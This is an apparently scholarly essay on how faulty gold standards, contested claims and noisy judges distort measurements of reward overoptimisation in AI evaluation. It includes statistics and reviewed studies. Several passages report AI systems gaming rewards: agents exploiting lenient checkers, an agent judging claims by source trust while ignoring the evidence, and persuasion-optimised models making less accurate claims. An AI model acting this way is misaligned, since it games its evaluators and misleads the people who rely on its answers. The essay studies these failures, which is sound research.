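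Establishing that an event had not happened was particularly difficult. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents answered it incorrectly because they found no news of additions and concluded there had been none. Searching the list would have settled the question, but the agents had difficulty using search forms. A forecaster trained on labels like these would learn to answer no to questions about anything obscure, and a gold standard with the same bias would mark those answers correct.

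Random errors in the labels encourage underconfident forecasts. If 5% of labels are wrong, an event with a 99% chance of happening will be labelled "yes" only about 94% of the time, so a forecaster who says 94% will get a better average score than one who says 99%. The penalty for saying 99% is small under the Brier score and larger under the logarithmic score, the other common measure, so Paleka and colleagues chose the Brier score.

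Combining the verdicts of several AI systems doesn't remove the errors they share. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three cheaper models settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Their combined verdict matched Kalshi's on 83.4% of the questions, only one percentage point better than the best single model. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three models were equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.5 independent votes. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, as confident models persuaded others to abandon correct answers.

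The accuracy is well below the 95% that Bosse and colleagues report, but Kota's models all read the same ten or fewer search results and couldn't look further. Bosse and colleagues' agents could search freely, and an earlier filter had kept only questions that looked certain to be resolvable. Kota's models did much better on the 47% of questions where they were unanimous and confident, matching Kalshi on 97.9% of them. An experimenter could use only those questions, but sport and finance would be overrepresented, because the models did best on them and worst on companies and cryptocurrency.

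Even with a perfect record of events, people could still dispute what a question meant. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, people bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the halftime show. She danced on a porch with other celebrities, and it was unclear whether she was singing along. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi found the case ambiguous and settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no. Polymarket, a rival market, ruled that she had performed, which some of its users disputed.

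Such disputes are uncommon. Kota cites a rate of about 1.5% for the system Polymarket uses, although some ambiguous cases may go unchallenged. When a question is disputed, the gold label depends on whose ruling the experimenter adopts. A 30% forecast that Cardi B would perform scores 0.49 under Polymarket's ruling of yes and would have scored 0.09 under a ruling of no. It can't be scored under Kalshi's settlement, which gives no yes-or-no outcome.

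## Claims on which competent judges disagree

Everyone who ruled on whether Cardi B performed at the halftime show could watch the same footage. They needed an agreed meaning of "perform" to settle the dispute, not more evidence. Judges also disagree for other reasons, and the reason affects what an experimenter can do about the gold label.

### Five sources of disagreement

Competent judges can disagree about a claim because it is vague. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from the test items of a fact-checking dataset. After the bookmaker Paddy Power deleted an offensive tweet, a spokesperson said it was a joke and that no offence was meant. Readers can reasonably differ over whether that was an apology.

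Judges may also disagree because they know different things. A reader who knows that "the Red Devils" are Manchester United can find support for a claim about the club in a match report where another reader finds none. In other cases, the evidence changes between judgements. On 9 April 2021, the fact-checking website Snopes gave an "unproven" rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact, another fact-checking site, rated it false.

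Judges also differ in how much precision they require. If a document gives a figure as 1000.3 and a statement says 1,000, a strict judge rejects the statement and a relaxed one accepts it. Finally, some claims contain a value judgement. Two doctors can agree on how often a medicine causes headaches and still disagree about whether it is "safe".

Strictly, a claim is contested when competent judges with the same evidence give different verdicts. Giving every judge the same dated file of evidence therefore removes disagreements that come from different or changing evidence. An experimenter can remove many of the others by rewording the claim or publishing a rule about rounding. Differences of value and honest differences about how to weigh incomplete evidence remain.

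Competent judges can agree on a claim that is publicly controversial. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. Lay judges assessed some of them in consultation with a single AI adviser that was often wrong. Accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among judges with mainstream views about the pandemic. It rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics, though a gain of that size could be due to chance. Lay judges' verdicts can therefore depend on whom the experimenter recruits, even when a good expert label exists.

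### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

Seo and colleagues tried to separate wrong labels from ambiguous items. They collected 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, each consisting of a document, a statement, and a label for whether the document supports the statement. (As in the TRUE datasets, the labels record support, not truth.) Reading every item would have taken too long, so they narrowed the search in three steps:

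1. Four language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, judged every item and explained their verdicts. The researchers kept the 40% of items on which at least one model contradicted the label.
2. Three AI judges examined the explanations, one for completeness, one for logical coherence and one for the soundness of each step. Only items that all three approved went further, which left 344.
3. Two of the researchers read each remaining item, at about four minutes apiece. They answered whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

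Two annotators checked the model's reasoning and agreed only 52.4% of the time in the first round. They then reviewed the cases on which they had disagreed. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they counted the label as wrong. If both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, they counted the model as wrong. They classed all other cases as ambiguous.

| Finding | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
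|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

Ambiguity was more common than the plain label errors that auditors of answer keys look for. The main problem was incomplete or indirect information in the document for 38% of the ambiguous items, vague language for 30%, a need for outside knowledge for 20%, and rounding or precision for 10%.

Seo and colleagues put the 159 ambiguous items in a set called GrayFacts and the other 1,590, with their labels corrected, in one called ClearFacts. They then scored nine models on the items before and after the cleaning. The scores below are macro F1, which averages performance on the "supported" and "not supported" labels. Guessing scores about 50 when the labels are balanced.

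| Model | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth, partly because ambiguous items were dropped and partly because labels were corrected. If one treats the scores as simple averages, which is only roughly right, dropping the ambiguous items alone would turn MiniCheck's 0.7 lead over o1 into a deficit of about 1.4. The corrected labels would account for the rest of the final 4.2 gap.

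The GrayFacts scores are far below guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest this is because the 14 datasets handle ambiguous cases differently, but how the items were selected must explain much of it. An item could enter GrayFacts only if one of four strong models had contradicted its label, so any model that reasons like those four was bound to do badly. The corrected labels have the same bias, as they did in Nahum and colleagues' audit. Seo and colleagues left the four selecting models out of the ranking, which helps, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them.

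Agreement between models is better evidence that the items are ambiguous, because it doesn't depend on the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed with each other on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

The instructions also affected which statements the models counted as "supported". One set told the models to accept a statement that the document strongly implied, and with it o1 accepted about 85% of the GrayFacts statements. Another set told them to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document, and included nine worked examples; with it, o1 accepted about 60%.

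The combined figure of 16% for wrong or ambiguous items doesn't apply to the original datasets. Before the search began, a language model removed roughly 42% of the candidate statements because they couldn't be checked as written ("Employees have 52 days to accept", for instance). No human reviewed ambiguous items on which all four models happened to match the label. The annotators also saw the model's explanation, which three AI judges had already accepted, and this may have made them more likely to agree with it.

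### How often professional fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers seem to be a better source of gold labels, because they investigate a claim for more than four minutes and publish their evidence. Several researchers have measured how often two fact-checking organisations reach the same verdict, and found agreement rates from about 70% to nearly 100%.

Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. PolitiFact has six ratings from "true" to "pants on fire", while the Fact Checker gives misleading statements one to four "Pinocchios". Poynter (2017) examined a preliminary version of her study, which covered 1,135 PolitiFact checks and 240 from the *Post*, all about candidates for president or vice-president. About 70 overlapped, and the study reported that 14 of these received "completely opposite" ratings.

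That description was misleading. Lim had converted both scales to five steps and then split each in two, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the split, such as one organisation's "half true" and the other's three Pinocchios, counted as contradictions. On the five-step scale, no claim had received the top rating from one organisation and either of the two lowest from the other.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used a much larger sample. (They also summarise Lim's published version from 2018, in which agreement was high on obvious truths and falsehoods and lower in between.) From 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles, a program picked out 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The ratings were identical for 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers read the other 228 and sorted them by cause:

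- In 98 cases the scales differed. Snopes has extra ratings such as "scam" and "miscaptioned".
- In 59 the two focused on different things. Both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" because their office budgets had grown.
- In 57 the program had matched two claims that were not really the same.
- In 13 Snopes found a claim unproven and PolitiFact found it false, as with DMX.
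- One was a real contradiction, over whether "anyone" in a newspaper column by the politician Ben Carson meant immigrants or all Americans.

Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, had found much higher consistency in checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns. According to Poynter, she treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives agreement rates of 95–100% for advertisements from those two elections.

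| Comparison | Claims | What counted as agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Press Institute, 2012 | 97 | A similar conclusion | 95–100% |
| Lim, preliminary version | 70 | The same half of the scale | 80% |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 | The identical rating | 69.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 | The same verdict after merging "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false" | 74.2% |
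| Lee and colleagues | 749 | No real contradiction | 99.9% |

Agreement rates vary mostly because studies define agreement differently. The choice of claims also matters, because fact-checkers mainly pick claims that look false. If 95% of the claims in a sample are inaccurate and two checkers independently label a random 95% of them inaccurate, they will agree on about 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the claims by chance.

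Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found the same pattern in statements that Donald Trump made as president. PolitiFact and the *Post* almost never differed on whether a statement was false, but their ratings of how false it was correlated at only 0.45. The correlation is low partly because the *Post*'s database left out true statements, and a narrow range of ratings lowers a correlation. The two differed more in which statements they selected, and the *Post*'s database lacked 22.6% of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse.

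The 99.9% figure therefore overstates the agreement that someone building a dataset would find. The two organisations' merged ratings still conflict on about a quarter of the matched claims, and a program that copied them could not identify which conflicts a careful reader could explain away. Agreement may also be lower on broad political questions. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared three organisations on climate change, racism and the national debt, and found that they differed substantially in the questions they asked and the answers they gave. In Lee and colleagues' summary, the organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, where a verdict depends on forecasts and on what one considers a serious consequence.

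### Whether agreement shows accuracy

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected to the whole method of fact-checking. They argued that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact and rate predictions about events that haven't happened. They saw in both practices an assumption that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them.

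Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and hadn't measured how common the faults were. She pointed to the high consistency in her own data and argued that fact-checking has a role as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

Uscinski (2015) argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases rather than because they have found the truth.

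An experimenter can address two of the original objections by splitting compound statements into single claims, as FActScore does, and by leaving predictions unlabelled until the outcome is known. Amazeen is also right that a few bad examples don't show how often fact-checkers go wrong. But Uscinski's answer identifies a gap in the evidence, since agreement among fact-checkers may reflect shared error. The organisations don't always work independently either, as when PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the earlier one from Snopes.

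To check the published verdicts independently, Markowitz and three colleagues researched ten of the statements without consulting any published fact-check. They were unanimous on eight and split three to one on the other two, where the dissenter thought the evidence too ambiguous for a verdict of "false". The result supports the published verdicts, but ten statements by one politician can't rule out a bias that the researchers share with the fact-checkers.

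No published experiment on overoptimisation appears to have used professional fact-checks as its gold standard. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In that study, 19 language models tried to change people's minds on 707 political issues. In some conditions, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, which is best-of-n with persuasion as the proxy. Language models and professional fact-checkers then assessed 466,769 claims from the conversations. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

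This is good evidence that selecting for persuasion can reduce accuracy. But the proxy did not measure truthfulness, and with so many claims, the language models presumably produced most of the verdicts. Comparing replies with and without selection also can't identify a turning point.

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) used fact-check labels as part of the reward. The researchers trained agents to match the labels on 311 claims, and every claim that came with a low-trust source was labelled "refutes". An agent could therefore earn the reward for those claims by checking the source and ignoring the evidence. A gold standard drawn from the same labels would not have revealed this problem.

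Anyone planning such an experiment also has fewer fact-checking organisations to draw on. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects, down from 464 in 2024.

### Three ways to label a contested claim

Suppose ten archaeologists read the same excavation reports and vote on the claim that Neanderthals deliberately buried their dead. Six vote true and four vote false. During training, a system's stated confidence in the claim rises from 0.6 to 1.0.

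An experimenter could give the claim the *majority label*, "true", and calculate the Brier score against that. She could use a *distributed label*, which means scoring the system against each archaeologist's verdict and taking the average:

at 0.6: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

at 1.0: 0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0 − 1)² = 0.40

Or she could exclude the claim from the test.

| Treatment | Brier score at 0.6 | Brier score at 1.0 | Apparent result |
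|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.16 | 0 | Improvement |
| Distributed label | 0.24 | 0.40 | Decline |
| Excluded | Not scored | Not scored | No change |

If a tenth of the claims in a test were like this one and nothing else changed, the overall score would improve by 0.016 with majority labels and worsen by 0.016 with distributed labels.

The case for the majority label is that Neanderthals either buried their dead or didn't, and the archaeologists are trying to find out which. If each archaeologist is independently right 80% of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority's two extra votes give odds of (0.8/0.2)² = 16 to 1, or a 94% probability that the majority is right. A confidence of 1.0 would then be closer to that probability than 0.6 would. But archaeologists that reliable would seldom split 6–4. If each is right only 60% of the time, the probability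 is 69%, and it is lower still if they all learned from the same books.

Majority labels are also simple to use. Mahmoud and colleagues chose their weak and strong proxies by comparing candidates with the majority vote of their three-model panel. GPT-4o-mini matched the majority on 76–82% of verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. However, majority labels treat a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote, so a system optimised against them learns to be certain about claims on which the judges disagreed.

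Distributed labels remove that incentive. For a confidence p and a share q of experts who say "true", the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. The system does best by reporting 60%, and a reader who sees that figure learns that the question is open. The second term, 0.24 here, is a floor that no system can get below, so an experimenter has to subtract it before comparing tests with different amounts of disagreement.

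This treatment rewards the system for predicting what experts think, which may differ from what happened to the Neanderthals. It also needs many experts for each claim. If the profession were evenly split, a panel of ten would still favour one side by at least 6–4 about three times out of four. The treatment also misrepresents disagreements about wording. If six archaeologists take "buried" to mean covered with earth and four take it to mean given a funeral, the best answer explains the two meanings instead of giving a confidence of 60%.

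Seo and colleagues excluded contested claims from ClearFacts. Exclusion suits vague claims and differences of value, which cannot fairly be labelled "true" or "false", and it leaves a test whose labels few people would dispute. But the test then doesn't show how a system handles open questions, and a system could become certain about all of them without changing its score. Seo and colleagues call for more testing on ambiguous statements because people and models often produce them.

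They kept the ambiguous items in a separate set, and an experimenter could do the same during training. She would leave contested claims, such as the claim that Neanderthals buried their dead, out of the main score but record the system's average confidence in them at every checkpoint. She would then see the rise in confidence from 0.6 to 1.0 without having to decide whether the claims are true.

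## How the gold standard moves the point where divergence appears

Changing how a contested claim is scored can turn an apparent improvement into an apparent decline. Errors in the gold standard can also move the point where divergence appears. For a few simple kinds of error, basic algebra gives the size and direction of the shift.

### One curve and several gold standards

The best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues is R = d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. In this example, R is the gain in true accuracy, a = 0.2 and b = 0.05. The values of a and b are invented, so any results calculated from them are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to reward-model scores, and accuracy may follow a different shape.

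The true peak is at d = a/(2b) = 2, which is 4 nats or about 148 candidates. If the system starts at 40% accuracy, it reaches 60% at the peak and is back at 40% when d = 4. The last three columns show what three faulty gold standards would report:

| d | KL (nats) | Candidates (n) | True accuracy | 10% random errors | Shared error adds 0.1·d | Strict key subtracts 0.1·d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
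| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 42% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 55% | 54% | 65% | 45% |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 60% | 58% | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 55% | 54% | 85% | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 40% | 42% | 80% | 0% |

### Errors that leave the peak in place

A constant offset does not change the curve's slope, a − 2b·d, so the peak stays at d = 2.

The "10% random errors" column uses the formula for random mistakes from Gupta and Joshi, which is easier to work with in this form:

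measured score = false-positive rate + J × true score

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The two rates are the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and the share of right answers that it rejects. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

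If 10% of verdicts are flipped at random, J = 0.8 and the measured score is 0.1 + 0.8 × the true score. Every difference in the true score is multiplied by 0.8, so the peak stays at d = 2, but the fall from 60% to 55% between d = 2 and d = 3 appears as a fall from 58% to 54%. Sampling error hardly changes, so the experimenter needs 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many questions to detect the fall equally clearly.

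Gupta and Joshi's survey, from October 2026, is about checkers that supply training rewards. The formula also applies to gold standards because the average verdict doesn't depend on how the verdicts are used. Their conclusions about training need more care when applied to gold standards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model of training in which a noisy checker merely slows learning if J is above 0 but makes the system steadily worse if J is below 0. Their experiments on Python problems found the same boundary.

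The mix of errors also mattered in those experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that, with J fixed at 0.3, final accuracy was 16.0 when the checker mostly rejected right answers and 14.6 when it mostly accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without noise. In a gold standard with a fixed J, the mix changes only the offset.

Random errors in the proxy can substantially lower accuracy under best-of-n. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) flipped 10% of the verdicts of an exact mathematics checker. As a training reward, the noisy checker produced 91% of the usual gain in one run and 106% in another. When it picked the best of 32 answers, accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 77.2% for the exact checker. Training averages over many verdicts, while selection relies on a single top-scoring answer. Flips in the proxy therefore change the true curve itself, unlike flips in the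 gold standard, which only make the curve harder to see.

Calculating J from published figures also requires care. Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for GPT-4o-mini against their panel on medical criteria. These figures and the 82.9% agreement rate add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts, and subtracting the two error figures from 1 doesn't give J. If the panel passed 30% of the criteria, the false-positive rate would be 10.3/70 = 14.7%, the false-negative rate 6.8/30 = 22.7%, and J about 0.63 instead of 0.83.

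### Errors that move the peak

Now suppose the proxy and the gold standard share a weakness for confident wrong answers, and optimisation makes such answers more common. In the illustration, this adds 0.1·d to the measured score:

measured gain = 0.2·d − 0.05·d² + 0.1·d = d(0.3 − 0.05·d)

This peaks at d = 3, or about 22,000 candidates. Between 148 and 22,000 candidates, the gold score rises while the answers get worse.

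A gold standard can also penalise real improvement. An outdated answer key can mark newly corrected facts wrong when optimisation makes the system more current, and a judge can mark true details wrong because the reference answer omits them. If the penalty is 0.1·d, the measured gain is d(0.1 − 0.05·d), which peaks at d = 1, or about six candidates. The experimenter would report overoptimisation while accuracy was still rising.

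An error of c·d in the gold standard moves the turning point by c/(2b), so the shift is larger when b is smaller. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies have a smaller b, so the turning points of the best proxies are the most sensitive to these errors. Their formula for reinforcement learning is R = d(a − b·log d), and there the same error multiplies the turning point by e^(c/b). With c = 0.1 and b = 0.05, that is a factor of 7.4 in d and 55 in KL divergence, although constants fitted to the two methods aren't directly comparable.

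A shared error may also grow faster than d. If it adds 0.05·d² to the measured score, it cancels the downward term and the score rises indefinitely. Something like this may have happened when Liu and colleagues' gold judge mistakenly gave the refusing model high scores.

An error of 0.1·d is large. Near the true peak, 40% of the answers are wrong, so the gold standard would have to accept an extra quarter of the wrong answers for every unit of d. An error of 0.025·d moves the peak only to d = 2.25, but that still raises the number of candidates at the peak from 148 to about 430.

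Human judges can drift this much or more. Wen and colleagues reported how often evaluators with three minutes per question misjudged answers about QuALITY stories. When half the answers are right, J is 1 minus twice the error rate. On that assumption, J fell from 0.18 to 0.04 in the run with the general reward and from 0.14 to −0.17 in the run with the task-specific reward. By the end of the task-specific run, a real improvement in accuracy would therefore have lowered approval.

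A proxy and a gold standard share all their errors when the proxy is used as its own gold standard, which Hou did by accident. One of his training rewards checked only the format of an answer. The software reused that reward for validation, so it reported near-perfect "accuracy" at all 80 steps. The exact checker later measured the two runs' accuracy at 26.0% and 22.5%.

### Which errors a system will find

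A model can learn to trigger a checker's errors only if they depend on something in the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about training step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and true accuracy had levelled off. If that checker had been the gold standard, measured accuracy would have been almost perfect.

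The checker's initial error rate did little to predict whether performance would collapse. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses asymmetrically around the right answer could make performance collapse, while accepting them symmetrically caused only a plateau, despite a higher error rate.

A gold standard that is not used as a reward is safer, because training rewards the system for exploiting the gold standard's errors only when the proxy shares them. A change in the system's style can still trigger other errors by chance. The protection also weakens if the developer repeatedly uses the gold score to choose between versions of the system.

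Some systematic errors stay roughly constant. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied real programming tests that accept some faulty programs. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common during training in any of the three model families, so as a gold standard, such tests would have acted much like a constant offset. However, the average does not show how concentrated the problem was. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify without running the training.

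### When a wrong answer key is not like random flips

A written answer key has the same errors each time it is used. On a two-option test, the formula for random flips describes the effect of these errors only if the system's true accuracy changes by the same amount on the questions with wrong keys as on the rest.

If the system learns the answer key's mistakes, measured accuracy can rise while true accuracy falls. Suppose 6% of the key's answers are wrong, the upper estimate for disputed TruthfulQA labels, and the proxy was built from the same reference answers. If the system starts by answering 60% of those questions correctly and ends by answering none correctly, true accuracy falls by 3.6 points. Measured accuracy rises by 3.6 points because the key counts each of the new wrong answers as correct.

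The formula also changes when answers are open-ended. A wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key, so wrong keys mostly cause right answers to be marked wrong. If 5% of the keys are wrong and there are no other errors, the measured score is about 0.95 times the true score. The measured score still peaks at the same point as the true score, as long as the errors are unrelated to what the system learns.

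An experimenter can average out a judge's random errors by regrading the same answers, but an error in the answer key recurs every time. Fixed errors do cancel when the experimenter compares two checkpoints at which a system gives the same answer, because the key marks that answer the same way both times. A judge that randomly flips 10% of its verdicts each time it grades would give different verdicts on 18% of such answers.

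### How many questions it takes to see a decline

Even a perfect key may reveal the turning point late. Suppose the experimenter grades 817 questions, the size of TruthfulQA, at each level of pressure and uses a new sample every time. With accuracy near one half, the standard error of the difference between two scores is

√(0.25/817 + 0.25/817) = 0.025

so two standard errors come to about 5 points. On the illustrative curve, accuracy is 0.05·(d − 2)² below its peak, which reaches 5 points only at d = 3. The experimenter would first see a clear decline near 22,000 candidates, although it begins at 148. Accuracy is also 5 points below its peak at d = 1, so the data could not clearly separate the true turning point from any level between about 6 and 22,000 candidates.

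Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends asking both systems the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Some questions are harder than others for almost any system, and this *paired comparison* removes much of the variation they cause. The variance of the difference is

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

and the covariance is usually positive, because systems tend to find the same questions easy.

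Pairing gives a moderate gain if each system answers each question once. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically halves the variance. With 817 questions, two standard errors would then be 3.5 points, and the decline would become visible at about 8,500 candidates.

Much of the remaining noise comes from randomness in the model's answers, and experimenters can reduce it by averaging several attempts at each question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. If averaging halved the standard error in the illustration, the decline would become detectable at about 2,200 candidates. With best-of-n, however, each extra attempt at that level requires another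 2,200 answers to every question.

As with Brier scores, a difference of two standard errors gives only about an even chance of detection. For an 80% chance, Miller's formula gives

number of questions = 7.85 × variance of the difference on one question / (size of the difference)²

Applied to a true decline of 5 points, with accuracy near one half and Wang's estimate of the gain from pairing, it gives these requirements:

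| Questions used | Perfect key | 10% of keys wrong | 10% of verdicts flipped afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ones at each level | 1,570 | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| The same ones at each level | 785 | 1,230 | 1,670 |

The middle column assumes a two-option test in which the wrong keys are unrelated to how the answers change. Fresh flips have a larger effect under pairing because they remove some of the agreement that makes pairing useful, which raises the factor from 1.56 to about 2.1.

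TruthfulQA has just enough questions for a paired test to detect a 5-point decline if the answer key is perfect. Detecting a 2-point decline requires 6.25 times as many questions in each cell. Questions that share a passage, like those in QuALITY, provide less independent information. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error three times as large.

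A smooth curve can also give false confidence. If an experimenter tests every checkpoint on the same questions, the wobble in the curve reflects only the randomness of the answers and, as Wang points out, cannot show how much the result would change with different questions. The highest point on a noisy curve is also a poor estimate of the turning point. If an experimenter tested ten equally accurate checkpoints, each on a separate sample of 817 questions, the best would appear about 2.7 points better than the average by luck alone.

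### The same runs under two standards

In several experiments described above, researchers measured the same optimised system in two ways. The figures for answered questions are calculated from the rates that Wei and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B without retrieved web pages. The F-score is calculated from the average precision and recall in Li and colleagues' experiment.

| Run | One standard | Another standard |
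|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, general reward | Timed approval: up 9.4 points | Answer key: almost no change |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong proxy, medical | Judges with the rubric: trained model preferred on 85.8% of questions | Judges without it: original preferred on 78.4% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak proxy, medical | Panel with the rubric: peak at step 250 | HealthBench: peak at step 200 |
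| Li and colleagues, reward for likely-true claims | Precision: 43.5% to 72.4% | F-score with K = 32: 52.5% to 48.9% |
| Wei and colleagues, three-level reward | Correct, of all questions: 30.6% to 24.9% | Correct, of those answered: 38.9% to 74.1% |
| Wei and colleagues, two-level reward | Correct, of all questions: 30.6% to 35.3% | Correct, of those answered: 38.9% to 35.4% |

The direction of change reverses in four of the six rows. Only the weak-proxy run has two gold-score curves, so it is the only one that allows a direct comparison of turning points. The two turning points are close together, whereas the proxy's own score was still at or near its highest at the end of training. The other rows compare finished systems with their starting points, so they can show that two standards give different results but not where each would peak.

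The rows also show different kinds of disagreement. Timed approval and the answer key are both supposed to measure whether an answer is right, so when they disagree, that is evidence that at least one of them is wrong. The last two rows use the same verdicts and differ only in how they count unanswered questions, so auditing the labels could not settle which figure is better.

The F-score in the fourth row falls if K, the target number of claims, is above roughly 25 and rises if K is below that, so a researcher who chose a lower K because they expected shorter answers would have reported an improvement. Chen and colleagues call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and avoid the problem by reporting the number of supported claims directly.

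### Reporting a range for the turning point

An experimenter needs gold standards that are likely to fail in different ways, such as a search-based checker and a human reader with an archive. A judge from another company is a weaker safeguard. Yang and colleagues used one and warn that it "is not ground truth".

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that uses no judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, had it write answers, and calculated how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns through training what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, the measure closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A judge's leniency can't affect this measure, but it depends on the same rubric, so it would miss anything the rubric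 leaves out.

The experimenter should also recheck the gold labels on answers from the optimised system. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a checker's error rates, or J, on the system's own outputs at the start and end of training. The formula for random errors then works in reverse:

true score = (measured score − false-positive rate) / J

Suppose the gold score rises from 58% at d = 2 to 63% at d = 3. An audit shows that the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 10% at d = 2, but that the false-positive rate rises to 30% at d = 3 while the false-negative rate stays at 10%. The corrected score falls from (0.58 − 0.10)/0.8 = 60% to (0.63 − 0.30)/0.6 = 55%.

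Small audits can't support such a correction on their own. If the experimenter rechecks 200 answers at d = 3, uncertainty in the two error rates alone gives the corrected 55% a margin of about 9 points either side. The sample also has to include answers on which the proxy and the gold standard agree. Concentrating on questions where errors are likely helps, as long as the experimenter weights the results to match the full test. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the study of leaky programming tests, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

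Reporting a single turning point suggests more precision than the experiment has. For each gold standard, the experimenter can resample the questions many times, find the curve's peak each time, and report the range that contains most of the peaks. If a curve is still rising at the highest level of optimisation tested, the experiment gives only a lower bound for the turning point. The experimenter should report the ranges from different gold standards separately, because averaging a lenient standard with a strict one gives the right answer only if their errors cancel.

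A wide range of estimates for the peak can still guide a decision. In the illustration, the strict key puts the peak at about 6 candidates, and the standard with the shared error puts it at about 22,000. True accuracy is 55% at both, five percentage points below the best available. Generating the larger number takes about 3,500 times as much compute, so a developer with no reason to trust one standard over the other should stop near the lower end.
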